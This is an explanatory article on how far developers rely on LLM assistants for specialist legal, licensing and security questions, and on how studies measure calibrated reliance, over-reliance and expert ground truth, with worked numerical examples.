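# How far developers should rely on LLM assistants for specialist judgements, and how this is measured

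## Specialist questions in software work and what it means to rely on a model

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a written request. Developers use assistants built on them, such as ChatGPT, mostly to write and repair code. They also ask these assistants questions that belong to other professions, such as whether a data flow breaks privacy law, whether two licences are compatible in one product, or whether a patch closes a security hole. Each of these questions calls for a *specialist judgement*, a decision in software work whose right answer depends on another field's expertise. Developers often cannot check the reply but still have to decide whether to act on it.

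Suppose a developer's fitness app records where its users run, a situation similar to the one that Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave 30 software professionals in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*. The company wants to store the records with a cloud provider in the United States, and the developer asks an assistant whether that is lawful. Some of the users live in the European Union, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, and EU law generally prohibits exporting personal data unless the company has a recognised basis for doing so. One basis is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, which covers the transfer only if the American provider participates. Another is a set of standard contractual clauses, which the company and the provider would have to sign.

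The answer also changes over time. The EU's highest court struck down both of the framework's predecessors, the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020. A "yes" that relied on Privacy Shield in 2019 was wrong by the end of 2020. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the US side of the current framework. In noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems called on the European Commission to withdraw its approval. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides see no threat to the framework, though a separate challenge is still before the EU court. The framework was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participants, but a careful answer at that time would have had to mention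 both the condition and the legal doubt.

### Answers that can be run and answers that cannot

Suppose the same developer had asked for a function that sorts workouts by date. The developer can run it on ten workouts and see within seconds if the order is wrong. This takes no special training, because a person who wants a sorted list knows what one looks like.

The transfer question has no equivalent. If the assistant wrongly answers "yes", the app uploads the records, the server stores them and every test passes. The case of the ride-hailing company Uber shows that software can run as intended for two years while doing what a regulator would call a serious violation. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data, including location information, to American servers, the German broadcaster DW reported. The Law Society of Ireland's *Dutch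 watchdog fines Uber €290 million* (2024) adds that the data was kept there for two years from August 2021, that Uber was not using the standard contractual clauses, and that the investigation followed a complaint from 170 French drivers. The penalty remains contested, as *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes three earlier Dutch fines on the company as unresolved. ChatGPT did not exist when the transfers began, so the case is not evidence about assistants.

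Faults in security answers can go unnoticed in the same way. A developer may accept code that builds a database query by inserting text typed by the user. The code returns the right rows for every ordinary search, but it also lets an attacker who types a fragment of query language read the rest of the table. Ordinary tests do not reveal this, so a tester has to know which attack to try.

The two kinds of answer are not perfectly distinct. A sorting function can contain a fault that ten test runs never trigger, and once a security specialist has written an attack as a test, anyone can run it. The important difference is whether the person asking can produce the test. A developer can write one for a sorting function, but for the legality of a data transfer there may be nothing to run, and the nearest thing to a test is a lawyer's opinion, which the developer lacked to begin with.

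### The same questions before language models

Programmers asked each other such questions before they could ask a model. *Evaluating Privacy Questions From Stack Overflow* (2023) describes developers and requirements analysts, especially in smaller companies, who asked privacy questions on Reddit and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *Your Privacy is Your Responsibility* (2025) cites earlier research that covered 1,733 privacy discussions on Stack Overflow alone.

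*Turning to Online Forums for Legal Information* (Kyi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) examines 319 posts from Reddit, Law Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow about "legitimate interests", one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits a company to process personal data. About half the posts asked technical questions, which the researchers took as a sign that developers had written them. One poster, in the researchers' paraphrase, would have hired a lawyer if the company had had the money. The researchers also assessed 94 Law Stack Exchange answers that the askers had marked as accepted, and found that these tended to be legally sound, though sometimes incomplete. This result is fairly encouraging for lay judgement, but it covers only one legal ground on one specialised site, and the data run into 2024, when some posters could already have consulted a model.

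Forum answers carry some signs of who wrote them. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (2024) notes that developers discussing legal rules online often begin with "IANAL", for "I am not a lawyer". These developers are being honest about their training, but the disclaimer does not help readers decide whether the advice is correct.

Licensing raises similar questions, because most software contains other people's code and each piece has its own terms. Almeida, Murphy and colleagues, in *Investigating Whether and How Software Developers Understand Open Source Software Licensing*, summarised 60 Stack Exchange posts that mention licences. Twenty-five were requests for a component or had little to do with licensing, but most of the others were questions about what a licence allows. In one, a developer wanted a map component for Android and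 was avoiding anything under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). One respondent explained that a program can use LGPL libraries without making its own code open source. Another objected that this requires a suitable mechanism for sharing libraries, which Android lacks because the finished app is a single file. Both replies sound reasonable, and the app would build and run whichever was right.

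*Do Software Developers Understand Open Source Licenses?* (Almeida, Murphy and Wilson, 2017) reports a survey of how well developers answer such questions themselves. It covered three licences. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes the software to pass on the same freedoms. The LGPL applies that duty to a library but lets proprietary programs use it. The Mozilla Public License (MPL) works file by file, so only changes to the licensed files have to stay open. Respondents read short scenarios about programmers and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". In one, John has built a task manager on a small database library and wants to publish it as open source. Respondents were asked whether he may release his program under the MPL if the library is under the GPL.

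An intellectual property lawyer with more than a decade's experience in open source licensing and related issues ruled on every case. These rulings served as the *expert ground truth*, meaning the answers set by qualified experts, or by tests they have designed, that researchers treat as correct when scoring everyone else. Almeida and colleagues dropped one badly worded scenario, which left 42 cases. They counted a case as correct when at least 70% of the 375 respondents agreed with the lawyer, and 26 cases (62%) met that threshold. The 62% is the share of cases that met the threshold, not the share of answers that were right or a typical developer's score.

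The respondents matched the lawyer whenever a scenario involved a single licence, even a complicated one, but they struggled with combinations. On John's question, 63.1% agreed with the lawyer and 14.7% were unsure; one participant did not know "to which point GPL is viral". Overall, the respondents matched the lawyer in 26 of 42 cases. The breakdown of the other 16 by pairs of licences adds up to only 12, and the paper does not explain the difference. Real projects usually combine licences too. *Do Software Developers Understand Open Source Licenses?* (Wilson, 2021), a short note on the survey by one of its co-authors, reports five different licences from a quick look through one medium-sized JavaScript project.

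The survey probably overstates how well developers in general would answer. More than 85% of the respondents had chosen a licence for a project before, 36% consulted outside resources such as Wikipedia while answering, and more than half of the 825 people who started never finished. However, the answers counted as right are one lawyer's reading of deliberately brief scenarios, and some disagreement may come from the wording.

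Almeida interviewed developers for the thesis *Investigating software developers' understanding of open source software licensing*. Those who could not settle a licence question followed company guidelines, sometimes ran detection tools, and tended to look for another component when one had an incompatible licence. Some rewrote the function themselves. These habits take time, but they spare the developer from judging a legal argument. An assistant that immediately answers questions about the developer's own project makes it tempting to skip them.

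### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Reliance* means acting on the model's answer. The developer of the fitness app relies on the assistant by moving the location records to the American server because the assistant answered "yes". *Trust* is an attitude towards the assistant, and a developer can have one without the other. A developer may doubt the answer and follow it anyway because the release is due on Friday, or believe it and still wait for the legal department because company rules require that.

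The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance. Experiments from the 1990s had already supported this distinction. In one by Bauhs and Cooke, described in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

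Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by observing what people do after seeing a recommendation (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024, *To Trust or Distrust AI*). Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 participants observe and rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. A model with separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the ratings better than a model with a single scale. A developer can apparently both trust and distrust an assistant to some degree, which is one more reason not to infer behaviour from a statement such as "I don't really trust it".

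*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong answer from the model, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a right one. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In their example of disuse, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Calibrated reliance* means accepting the model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

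| | The developer acts on the answer | The developer rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Calibrated reliance | Under-reliance |
| The answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Calibrated reliance |

A developer who rejects a model's wrong answer still has to find the right one. They may go back to their earlier opinion, which may be just as mistaken, or look for better advice.

The idea of calibration also comes from automation research and predates Lee and See's paper. Mehrotra and colleagues trace it to a model that Muir proposed in 1987 and to work by Lee and Moray in 1994. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They also define *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity*, which is how far trust attaches to a particular function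 or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

An invented example shows why specificity matters. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about single licences and 40 of 100 about combinations of licences. Its overall accuracy is 65%, so a developer who expects it to be right about 65% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but that expectation doesn't help them judge any particular answer. If they accept every answer, they accept 70 wrong ones. If they know about the difference and accept only the answers about single licences, they accept 10 wrong answers and reject 40 right ones. This is better, but still far from calibrated reliance, which requires the developer to tell right answers from wrong ones within each group.

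In work on language models, "calibration" has a second meaning that describes the model rather than the person. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence tracks its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other, because a developer may ignore a model's accurate reports of uncertainty, and a careful developer may learn to discount a model that always states high confidence.

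### What a developer can go by

A developer who cannot test an answer can still judge it by other information. Scharowski and colleagues use the term *trustworthiness cues* for anything that can contribute to a person's assessment of whether to trust a system. The most immediate cue is fluency. The reply about the fitness app may be well organised and use data protection vocabulary correctly, but a wrong reply can be just as fluent. The reply may also fit what the developer already believed, for instance that a large American provider must be legal to use in Europe. How much weight that agreement deserves depends on the developer's grounds for the belief.

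Cited sources are more promising because the developer can open them. If the reply cites Article 46 of the GDPR, the developer can confirm within a minute that the article exists and deals with standard contractual clauses. The citation does not settle whether the clauses in this company's contract are adequate for these data, which is a separate legal question.

Trust also depends on the model's record, which Lee and See count under "performance", one of their three bases of trust. For code, a developer adds to this record daily, since each function works or fails soon after the model writes it. Legal answers rarely produce feedback, and when it comes, it may come years later as a letter from a regulator. The developer's record of the model is therefore mostly about coding, and the developer can extend trust earned there to privacy law without any evidence that this is justified. In Lee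 and See's terms, this is trust with low functional specificity.

The consequences of an error affect how much checking is worthwhile, but they have no bearing on whether the answer is right. A developer might reasonably accept an unchecked answer about where in the app to display a licence notice, but take the question about location data to a lawyer, even if the two answers looked equally convincing.

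## How reliance is measured, and why agreement is not accuracy

When a developer gives the same answer as the model, the model may have persuaded them, or they may already have held that opinion. To tell the two apart, researchers usually ask participants for their own answer before showing them the model's. The method comes from psychological research on advice, in which a "judge" makes a decision, hears from an "advisor" and then decides again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned it into a way of scoring reliance on AI. It is now close to standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked participants for their own answer first.

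### The two-step procedure

For the question about John's task manager in the licensing survey, a participant first answers "yes" or "no" alone, which gives the *unaided answer*. The participant then sees the model's answer and gives a final answer, which may differ from the unaided one. Afterwards, the researchers score all three answers against the expert ground truth.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the procedure on a task outside software. They recruited 200 people online and showed each one 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some invented by paid crowd workers. Participants judged each review, rated their confidence, saw a text classifier's verdict and could then revise their own. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the classifier. Each correct decision earned 12 cents. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its verdicts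 were wrong. With an ordinary selection, each participant would have seen only two or three errors, too few to show how that person deals with them.

### A hundred licence questions

Suppose a developer answers 100 yes/no questions about combining licences, and a lawyer has ruled on every one. The developer's unaided answer and the model's answer are both right on 45 questions. Only the developer is right on 15, only the model is right on 25, and neither is right on the other 15. The developer alone would score 60% and the model alone 70%.

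Each question has only two possible answers, so when the developer and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 40 questions. The model is right on 25 of these, and the developer adopts its answer on 20. The developer is right on the other 15, but keeps the unaided answer on 6 and switches to the model's wrong answer on 9. The developer changes no answers on the questions where the two agreed from the start.

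| Unaided answer | Model's answer | Final answer | Questions | Judged by the final answer alone | Judged against the unaided answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 45 | Calibrated reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Calibrated reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
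| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 | Calibrated reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Calibrated reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Over-reliance | Left out |

All the usual measures are fractions calculated from these counts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives most of them in the form used here. Schemmer and colleagues introduced two of them, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR).

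| Measure | Counted cases | Out of | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the model's | All questions | 89/100 = 89% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the model's answer | Questions where the unaided answer differed from the model's | 29/40 = 72.5% |
| Accuracy | Final answers that match the expert ground truth | All questions | 71/100 = 71% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong model answers that the person accepts | All wrong model answers | 24/30 = 80% |
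| Under-reliance rate | Right model answers that the person rejects | All right model answers | 5/70 = 7% |
| RAIR | Right model answers that the person adopts | Questions where the person was wrong and the model right | 20/25 = 0.8 |
| RSR | Right unaided answers that the person keeps | Questions where the person was right and the model wrong | 6/15 = 0.4 |

The agreement rate and the switch rate do not measure who was right. If the same developer had adopted all 15 of the wrong answers in dispute and only 14 of the 25 right ones, accuracy would have fallen to 59%. If the developer had adopted all 25 right answers and only 4 wrong ones, accuracy would have risen to 81%. In both cases, the agreement rate would still have been 89% and the switch rate 72.5%.

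Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it measures how well the developer did but not why. The developer's 71% is barely better than the model's 70%, and well below the 85% they could have reached by choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it. (Both were wrong on the other 15 questions.) RAIR and RSR help explain the gap. This developer readily accepts correction, with a RAIR of 0.8, but gives up most of their own right answers when the model contradicts them.

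Schemmer and colleagues also derive the condition under which a person with a model beats the model alone. The person gains on the model whenever they hold on to a right answer against a wrong one, and loses whenever they turn a right answer down. The gains therefore have to exceed the losses:

RSR × (questions where only the person was right) > (1 − RAIR) × (questions where only the model was right)

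In the example this is 0.4 × 15 = 6 against 0.2 × 25 = 5, so the developer beats the model by one question. The formula assumes, as the example does, that nothing changes where the two agreed from the start. By the same formula, a given RSR can be enough with one model and not with another. If a better model left only 10 questions on which the developer alone was right, an RSR of 0.4 would save 4 answers, and the developer would need a higher RAIR to break even.

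Studies need to report RAIR and RSR together, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. Judged by RAIR alone, the examples would look like an improvement. A combined score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants rejected wrong advice no more often (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them).

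In the hotel review experiment, the group without highlighted words had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. These people mostly stuck to their own judgement, whether or not it was right. Highlighting raised RAIR to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and barely changed RSR. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (53.9% and 56.3%), so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of this.

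### Two meanings of over-reliance

The last two columns of the first table differ in how they treat the 15 questions that the developer and the model both got wrong. Judged by the final answer alone, the developer accepted 24 of the model's 30 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%. Schemmer and colleagues consider only the 15 of those 30 questions that the developer had first answered correctly. The developer gave up the right answer on 9 of them, a rate of 60%. Under-reliance is higher by their measure, at 5 of 25 (20%) instead of 5 of 70 (7%). Two papers could therefore report different over-reliance and under-reliance rates for the same developer.

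Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of initial agreement because nobody can observe whether the person relied on the model or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the same position. Leading a person away from a right answer is also morally different from confirming a mistake they would have made anyway. Still, a company that ships a product with an incompatible licence has the same problem in both cases. The broad count, which includes initial agreement, is better for estimating how many of the model's errors survive human review, and the narrow count is better for estimating how much the model influenced people.

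Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments use the broad definition and ten use Schemmer and colleagues' definition. The other two follow a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, which uses "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where a person replaces a wrong answer with the model's right one. In this scheme, "over-reliance" describes the direction of the model's influence, so it can be a good thing. Readers need to check the denominators before comparing rates across studies.

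### What an agreement rate says about accuracy

Some studies report only how often the model was right and how often people agreed with it. For yes/no questions, these two numbers limit people's accuracy to a range. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) proves this in three separate cases, which can be combined into one short formula.

Let *p* be the share of questions on which the model is right, *r* the share on which the person's final answer agrees with the model's, and *a* the share on which both hold, so that the person accepts a right answer. The person can be correct in two ways:

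- by accepting a right answer, which happens on a share *a* of the questions;
- by rejecting a wrong one. The model is wrong on 1 − *p* of the questions and the person accepts *r* − *a* of those, which leaves 1 − *p* − *r* + *a*.

Adding the two gives accuracy = 1 − *p* − *r* + 2*a*. With *p* and *r* fixed, everything depends on *a*. It cannot be larger than *p* or *r*, whichever is smaller, and putting in that value gives a maximum accuracy of 1 − |*p* − *r*|. It also cannot be smaller than zero, or smaller than *p* + *r* − 1, since two groups that add up to more than the whole must overlap by at least the excess. This gives a minimum of |*p* + *r* − 1|. So

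|*p* + *r* − 1| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |*p* − *r*|

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a developer agrees with it 90% of the time. Out of 100 questions, the developer rejects 10 answers. The developer's accuracy is 80% if all 10 were wrong and 60% if all 10 were right. If the developer rejects answers at random, about 7 of the 10 will be right and 3 wrong, so accuracy will be about 66%, lower than the 70% from accepting everything. Schoeffer and colleagues show that random rejections lower expected accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time.

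Real participants can do about as badly as that. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the model was right in about 67% of cases and people who saw static explanations agreed with it in 86%. These people were right in 61.5% of cases, while rejecting the same share of the model's answers at random would have given about 62.5%. They overrode right answers in 10% of all cases and wrong answers in only 4%. Their disagreement made the results worse than the model's alone, even though it looks like critical judgement.

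In a small sample, a person can also beat the model by luck. If a model gets 7 of 10 questions right and a person accepts 7 of its answers at random, the person scores higher than the model 18.3% of the time, according to Schoeffer and colleagues. The developer in the worked example may also have been lucky. Someone who chose at random which 11 of the 40 disputed answers to keep would score 71% or more about 16% of the time, so one developer's result on 100 questions is weak evidence of skill.

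#### When the model is nearly always right

The range narrows as *p* approaches 1. If a model is right 98% of the time and a developer agrees with it 90% of the time, the developer's accuracy must lie between 88% and 92%. If the model were always right, accuracy would equal the agreement rate, because every rejection would be a mistake. The developer also has less room to improve on the model as *p* rises. To be more accurate than the model, the developer must agree with it on more than 2*p* − 1 of the questions, which is 40% when the model is right 70% of the time, 80% when it is right 90% of the time, and 96% when it is right 98% of the time.

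In that situation, agreement is a fairly good proxy for accuracy, but only if someone has shown that the model is nearly always right on that kind of question.

The errors that remain are also hard to study. A model that is right 98% of the time makes two errors in 100 questions, and the developer may have known the answer to neither, which leaves RSR with a denominator of zero. Researchers can oversample the errors, as Schemmer and colleagues did, or plant them in a *manipulated assistant*, which gives a wrong answer that the experimenters have chosen. Seven of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used a simulated AI. Such designs measure how people respond to the errors they meet. The number of errors people accept in ordinary work also depends on how often the model makes them. It can't be estimated simply by multiplying the model's error rate by the acceptance rate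 from an experiment, because people adjust to the model they have. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly capable AI and too little on less capable AI.

### Accepting too many answers, or the wrong ones

A developer who rejects one answer in ten at random from a model that is right 70% of the time will, on average, accept 27 wrong answers and reject 7 right ones in 100 questions, making 34 mistakes. Because most of these mistakes are wrong answers accepted, they suggest that the developer relies on the model too much. But accepting every answer would have produced only 30 mistakes, which suggests that the developer relies on it too little.

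In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions because it mixes the task of deciding how often to follow the model with the task of working out which of its answers to follow. Their framework measures the loss from failing at each task by comparing the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who can choose only between the person's unaided answer and the model's.

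The calculation uses four scores, which the worked example can supply:

- The *rational baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the model or always keeping the unaided answer. Here it is 70%.
- The *rational benchmark* is the score of a decision-maker who makes the best possible choice on each question. If that choice could be perfect, it is 85%.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score anyone could reach while adopting the model's answer as often as this person did. The developer adopted 29 of the 40 disputed answers, though only 25 were right. The best possible set of 29 contains those 25 and 4 wrong ones, which gives 81%.
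- The person's actual score is 71%.

The drop from 85% to 81% is the *reliance loss*, the accuracy lost by adopting too many answers, and the drop from 81% to 71% is the *discrimination loss*, the accuracy lost by adopting the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues divide both by the distance between baseline and benchmark, here 15 points, to make experiments comparable. The reliance loss is then 27% of the possible gain and the discrimination loss is 67%, while the developer has achieved the remaining 7%. A warning to trust the model less addresses the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

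Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as good as they were. Bansal and colleagues reported that people and AI together did better than either alone and that explanations added no further improvement. They suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted too many of the AI's answers, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations could be designed to show where the AI tends to fail, rather than to raise or lower trust overall.

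The result depends on the quality of the rational benchmark, which is the framework's weakest point. The developer can score 85% only if something observable separates the 25 disputed questions the model gets right from the 15 it gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If the errors on the licence questions were random, the most rational policy would be to adopt the model's answers to all 40 disputed questions, for a score of 70%. The developer would then have no discrimination loss.

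Guo and colleagues deal with this by estimating the benchmark twice. For the high estimate, they assume a rational person could have foreseen every outcome in the data. For the low one, they group similar cases and ask what a person could have learned from the groups. Their main results use the high estimate, but they report that the low one supports the same conclusions. The gap between the two could be large for legal questions, since only a lawyer may be able to see the detail that reveals an error.

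The framework scores decisions by their payoffs, so it can give some mistakes more weight than others, whereas the measures in the table above count a needless licence notice and an unlawful transfer of location data as one error each. A researcher who knows roughly what each mistake would cost a company can include those costs in the scoring rule, which changes the ideal rate of acceptance.

### The effect of asking first

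Asking participants for an unaided answer first changes the situation researchers want to observe. Participants who have just worked through a question are better prepared to judge the model's reply, but they may also cling to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge both effects and suspect that the second helps explain the low RAIR in their experiment. They call their measurement an approximation of real behaviour.

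Evidence on the size of the distortion is mixed. In an image classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often and were less accurate. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, one of three that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. There was no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered first and those who saw the AI's prediction straight away.

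To get around the problem, researchers can have participants answer every question alone and repeat the whole set later with the model, which at least separates the two answers in time. They can also estimate what people would have said from the answers of others who worked without a model. Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to do this, so they could infer how far people rely on advice without first asking for their own answers.

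Developers may also have no opinion to record on a specialist question, like the survey respondents who were unsure about John's program. A two-step experiment that offers only "yes" and "no" forces them to guess, and on a balanced set of questions about half of their guesses will be right. If they guess correctly and then follow a wrong answer from the model, RSR counts this as abandoning a correct judgement, even though they were only guessing. An "unsure" option or a confidence rating would let researchers separate guesses from judgements. Without one, a low RSR among developers answering legal questions may partly reflect how little they knew beforehand.

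### Answers that are only partly right

The arithmetic so far applies to questions with two possible answers, where rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. With four options, the upper limit on accuracy stays the same, but a person can replace one wrong answer with another. If the model is right 70% of the time and the person rejects one answer in ten at random, accuracy can be anywhere from 63% to 66%, depending on how often their replacement answers are right. Schoeffer and colleagues note that their framework cannot yet infer which rejections were correct when there are more than two options. Schemmer and colleagues restrict their measures to classification tasks but suggest that numerical estimates could follow.

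Language models rarely answer a licence question with one word. A typical reply might be that the developer may use the library if the app links to it in a certain way and includes a notice. The lawyer may agree with all of this except the linking condition. The developer may add the notice but ignore the linking condition. This case fits none of the eight rows in the table, because the model was partly right and the developer partly relied on it.

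Researchers can make such replies scorable by asking for a verdict at the end, or by splitting each reply into claims and scoring them individually. A final verdict can be right for the wrong reason, which matters to a developer who will apply the same reason to the next library. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension of RAIR and RSR, by Morrison and colleagues, that covers this case by scoring the explanation separately from the answer. Splitting a reply into claims produces more data, but the claims depend on each other, so a developer who believes the first has a reason to believe the rest.

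Other researchers measure reliance without counting acceptances. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a conversational assistant with a dashboard for industrial decisions, and measures how willing participants said they were to rely on the system for later tasks. This measure is practical when there are no separate recommendations to accept or reject, but it records an intention, which can differ from what people do.

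*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares participants' questionnaire answers about how much they relied on the AI with how often they followed its advice. Participants who reported more reliance followed the advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), with stated reliance accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right, so even a perfect correlation would show only that stated reliance predicts agreement with the AI.

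### Agreement as a substitute for calibrated trust

Researchers have also used agreement rates, which are easy to collect, as evidence about trust. Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that studies of trust calibration and studies of appropriate reliance measure largely the same thing, such as how often users agree with the AI and follow it, although the two concepts are distinct. Scharowski and colleagues go further and hold that a study that records only behaviour has not measured trust.

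Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI, and measured trust as the rate at which they accepted its verdicts. Both trust and performance rose as people received more information from the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained very little from consulting their own judgement. Almost anything that made people accept more verdicts would therefore have improved their scores. The rise in acceptance may have reflected growing trust, but it could not show that the trust was calibrated. That would require people to accept fewer verdicts when the AI was wrong, and the experiment gave them hardly any good reason to reject one.

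Benk and Sokol also raise a more basic objection to the work of Guo and colleagues, among others. Calibration requires somebody to know the correct answer and the question to stay the same while the person answers it. In their example, a hiker follows a correct recommendation to take the shorter path, finds no shelter there when a storm breaks, and slips on the wet ground. Because the hiker accepted a correct recommendation, this would count as a success on every measure in this section. Benk and Sokol accept that Guo and colleagues' framework works well once the decision problem is settled, but argue that the interesting difficulties come before that point.

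This applies to some specialist judgements more than to others. Whether the MPL and the GPL allow a particular combination is fairly well defined, and a lawyer can rule on it in advance. Whether a company should send location data to an American provider is less well defined, because a good adviser might ask why the app needs to store exact routes at all, or suggest a European provider. The developers Almeida interviewed did something similar when they looked for another component, but a two-step experiment would have made them choose "yes" or "no".

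## How the right answer is established, and how often models give it

A lawyer can rule on a licence question in advance, but another lawyer may rule differently, which changes every score calculated from the ruling. In the example of the 100 licence questions, the developer gave up nine right answers for the model's wrong ones. If a second lawyer decides that the model was right on five of those nine, the RSR rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the RAIR from 0.8 to 0.83, and accuracy from 71% to 76%, even though the developer's answers are the same.

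### Ways of fixing the right answer

The simplest method is to ask one expert, as Almeida and colleagues did for their 42 licence cases. One person's rulings tend to be consistent, but they can't show where another expert would disagree, and any gap in the expert's knowledge carries over into the answer key.

Several experts can answer separately and then settle their differences. For *LicenseGPT*, Tan, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) had four intellectual property lawyers, with 8 to 20 years' experience, judge whether the licences of 500 public datasets, of the kind companies use to train AI, allowed commercial use. The lawyers labelled each licence separately, then met to agree on a final label. Such a meeting catches slips, such as an overlooked clause. It can also hide real disagreement, because the final label is the same whether all four agreed at once or the most senior lawyer persuaded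 the others.

The lawyers could also label a licence "unclear", and did so for some. The terms of CIFAR-10, a collection of images, request a citation but don't mention commercial use. The lawyers advised reading the full agreement or asking the dataset's creator. ImageNet, another image collection, restricts commercial use, but Tan and colleagues cite an argument that a company might still be able to sell the output of a model trained on it, since the company would not be using the images directly. The expert answer in such cases is that the licence doesn't settle the question. In a test that accepts only "yes" or "no", a model would get no credit for that answer but would have an even chance of a point if it guessed.

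Grading longer replies takes more than a label. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 questions based on their own work and on what clients ask them. With each question, the professional also wrote a rubric, a list of 10 to 30 statements about the reply that a grader can mark true or false. Each statement is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a reply can lose points, for example by discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A second expert reviewed and edited each question, and independent experts who later checked the finished rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the statements.

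A rubric shows where a reply went wrong, but the total score can mislead. Suppose a rubric about using an LGPL library in a closed app gives 10 points for stating the linking condition and 6, 5 and 4 points for three less important matters. A reply that covers everything except the linking condition earns 15 of 25 points, or 0.6, while one that states only the linking condition earns 0.4. A developer who follows the higher-scoring reply may breach the licence. A rubric also gives no credit for a good point its author did not think of.

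People also take professional examinations, so a model's score can be compared with a pass mark. But these exams test what a profession expects of its entrants, which may not include the developer's question. Multiple-choice questions also identify the issue and include the right answer among the options. A developer who asks where to store records gets no such help, and may not know that the question has a legal side.

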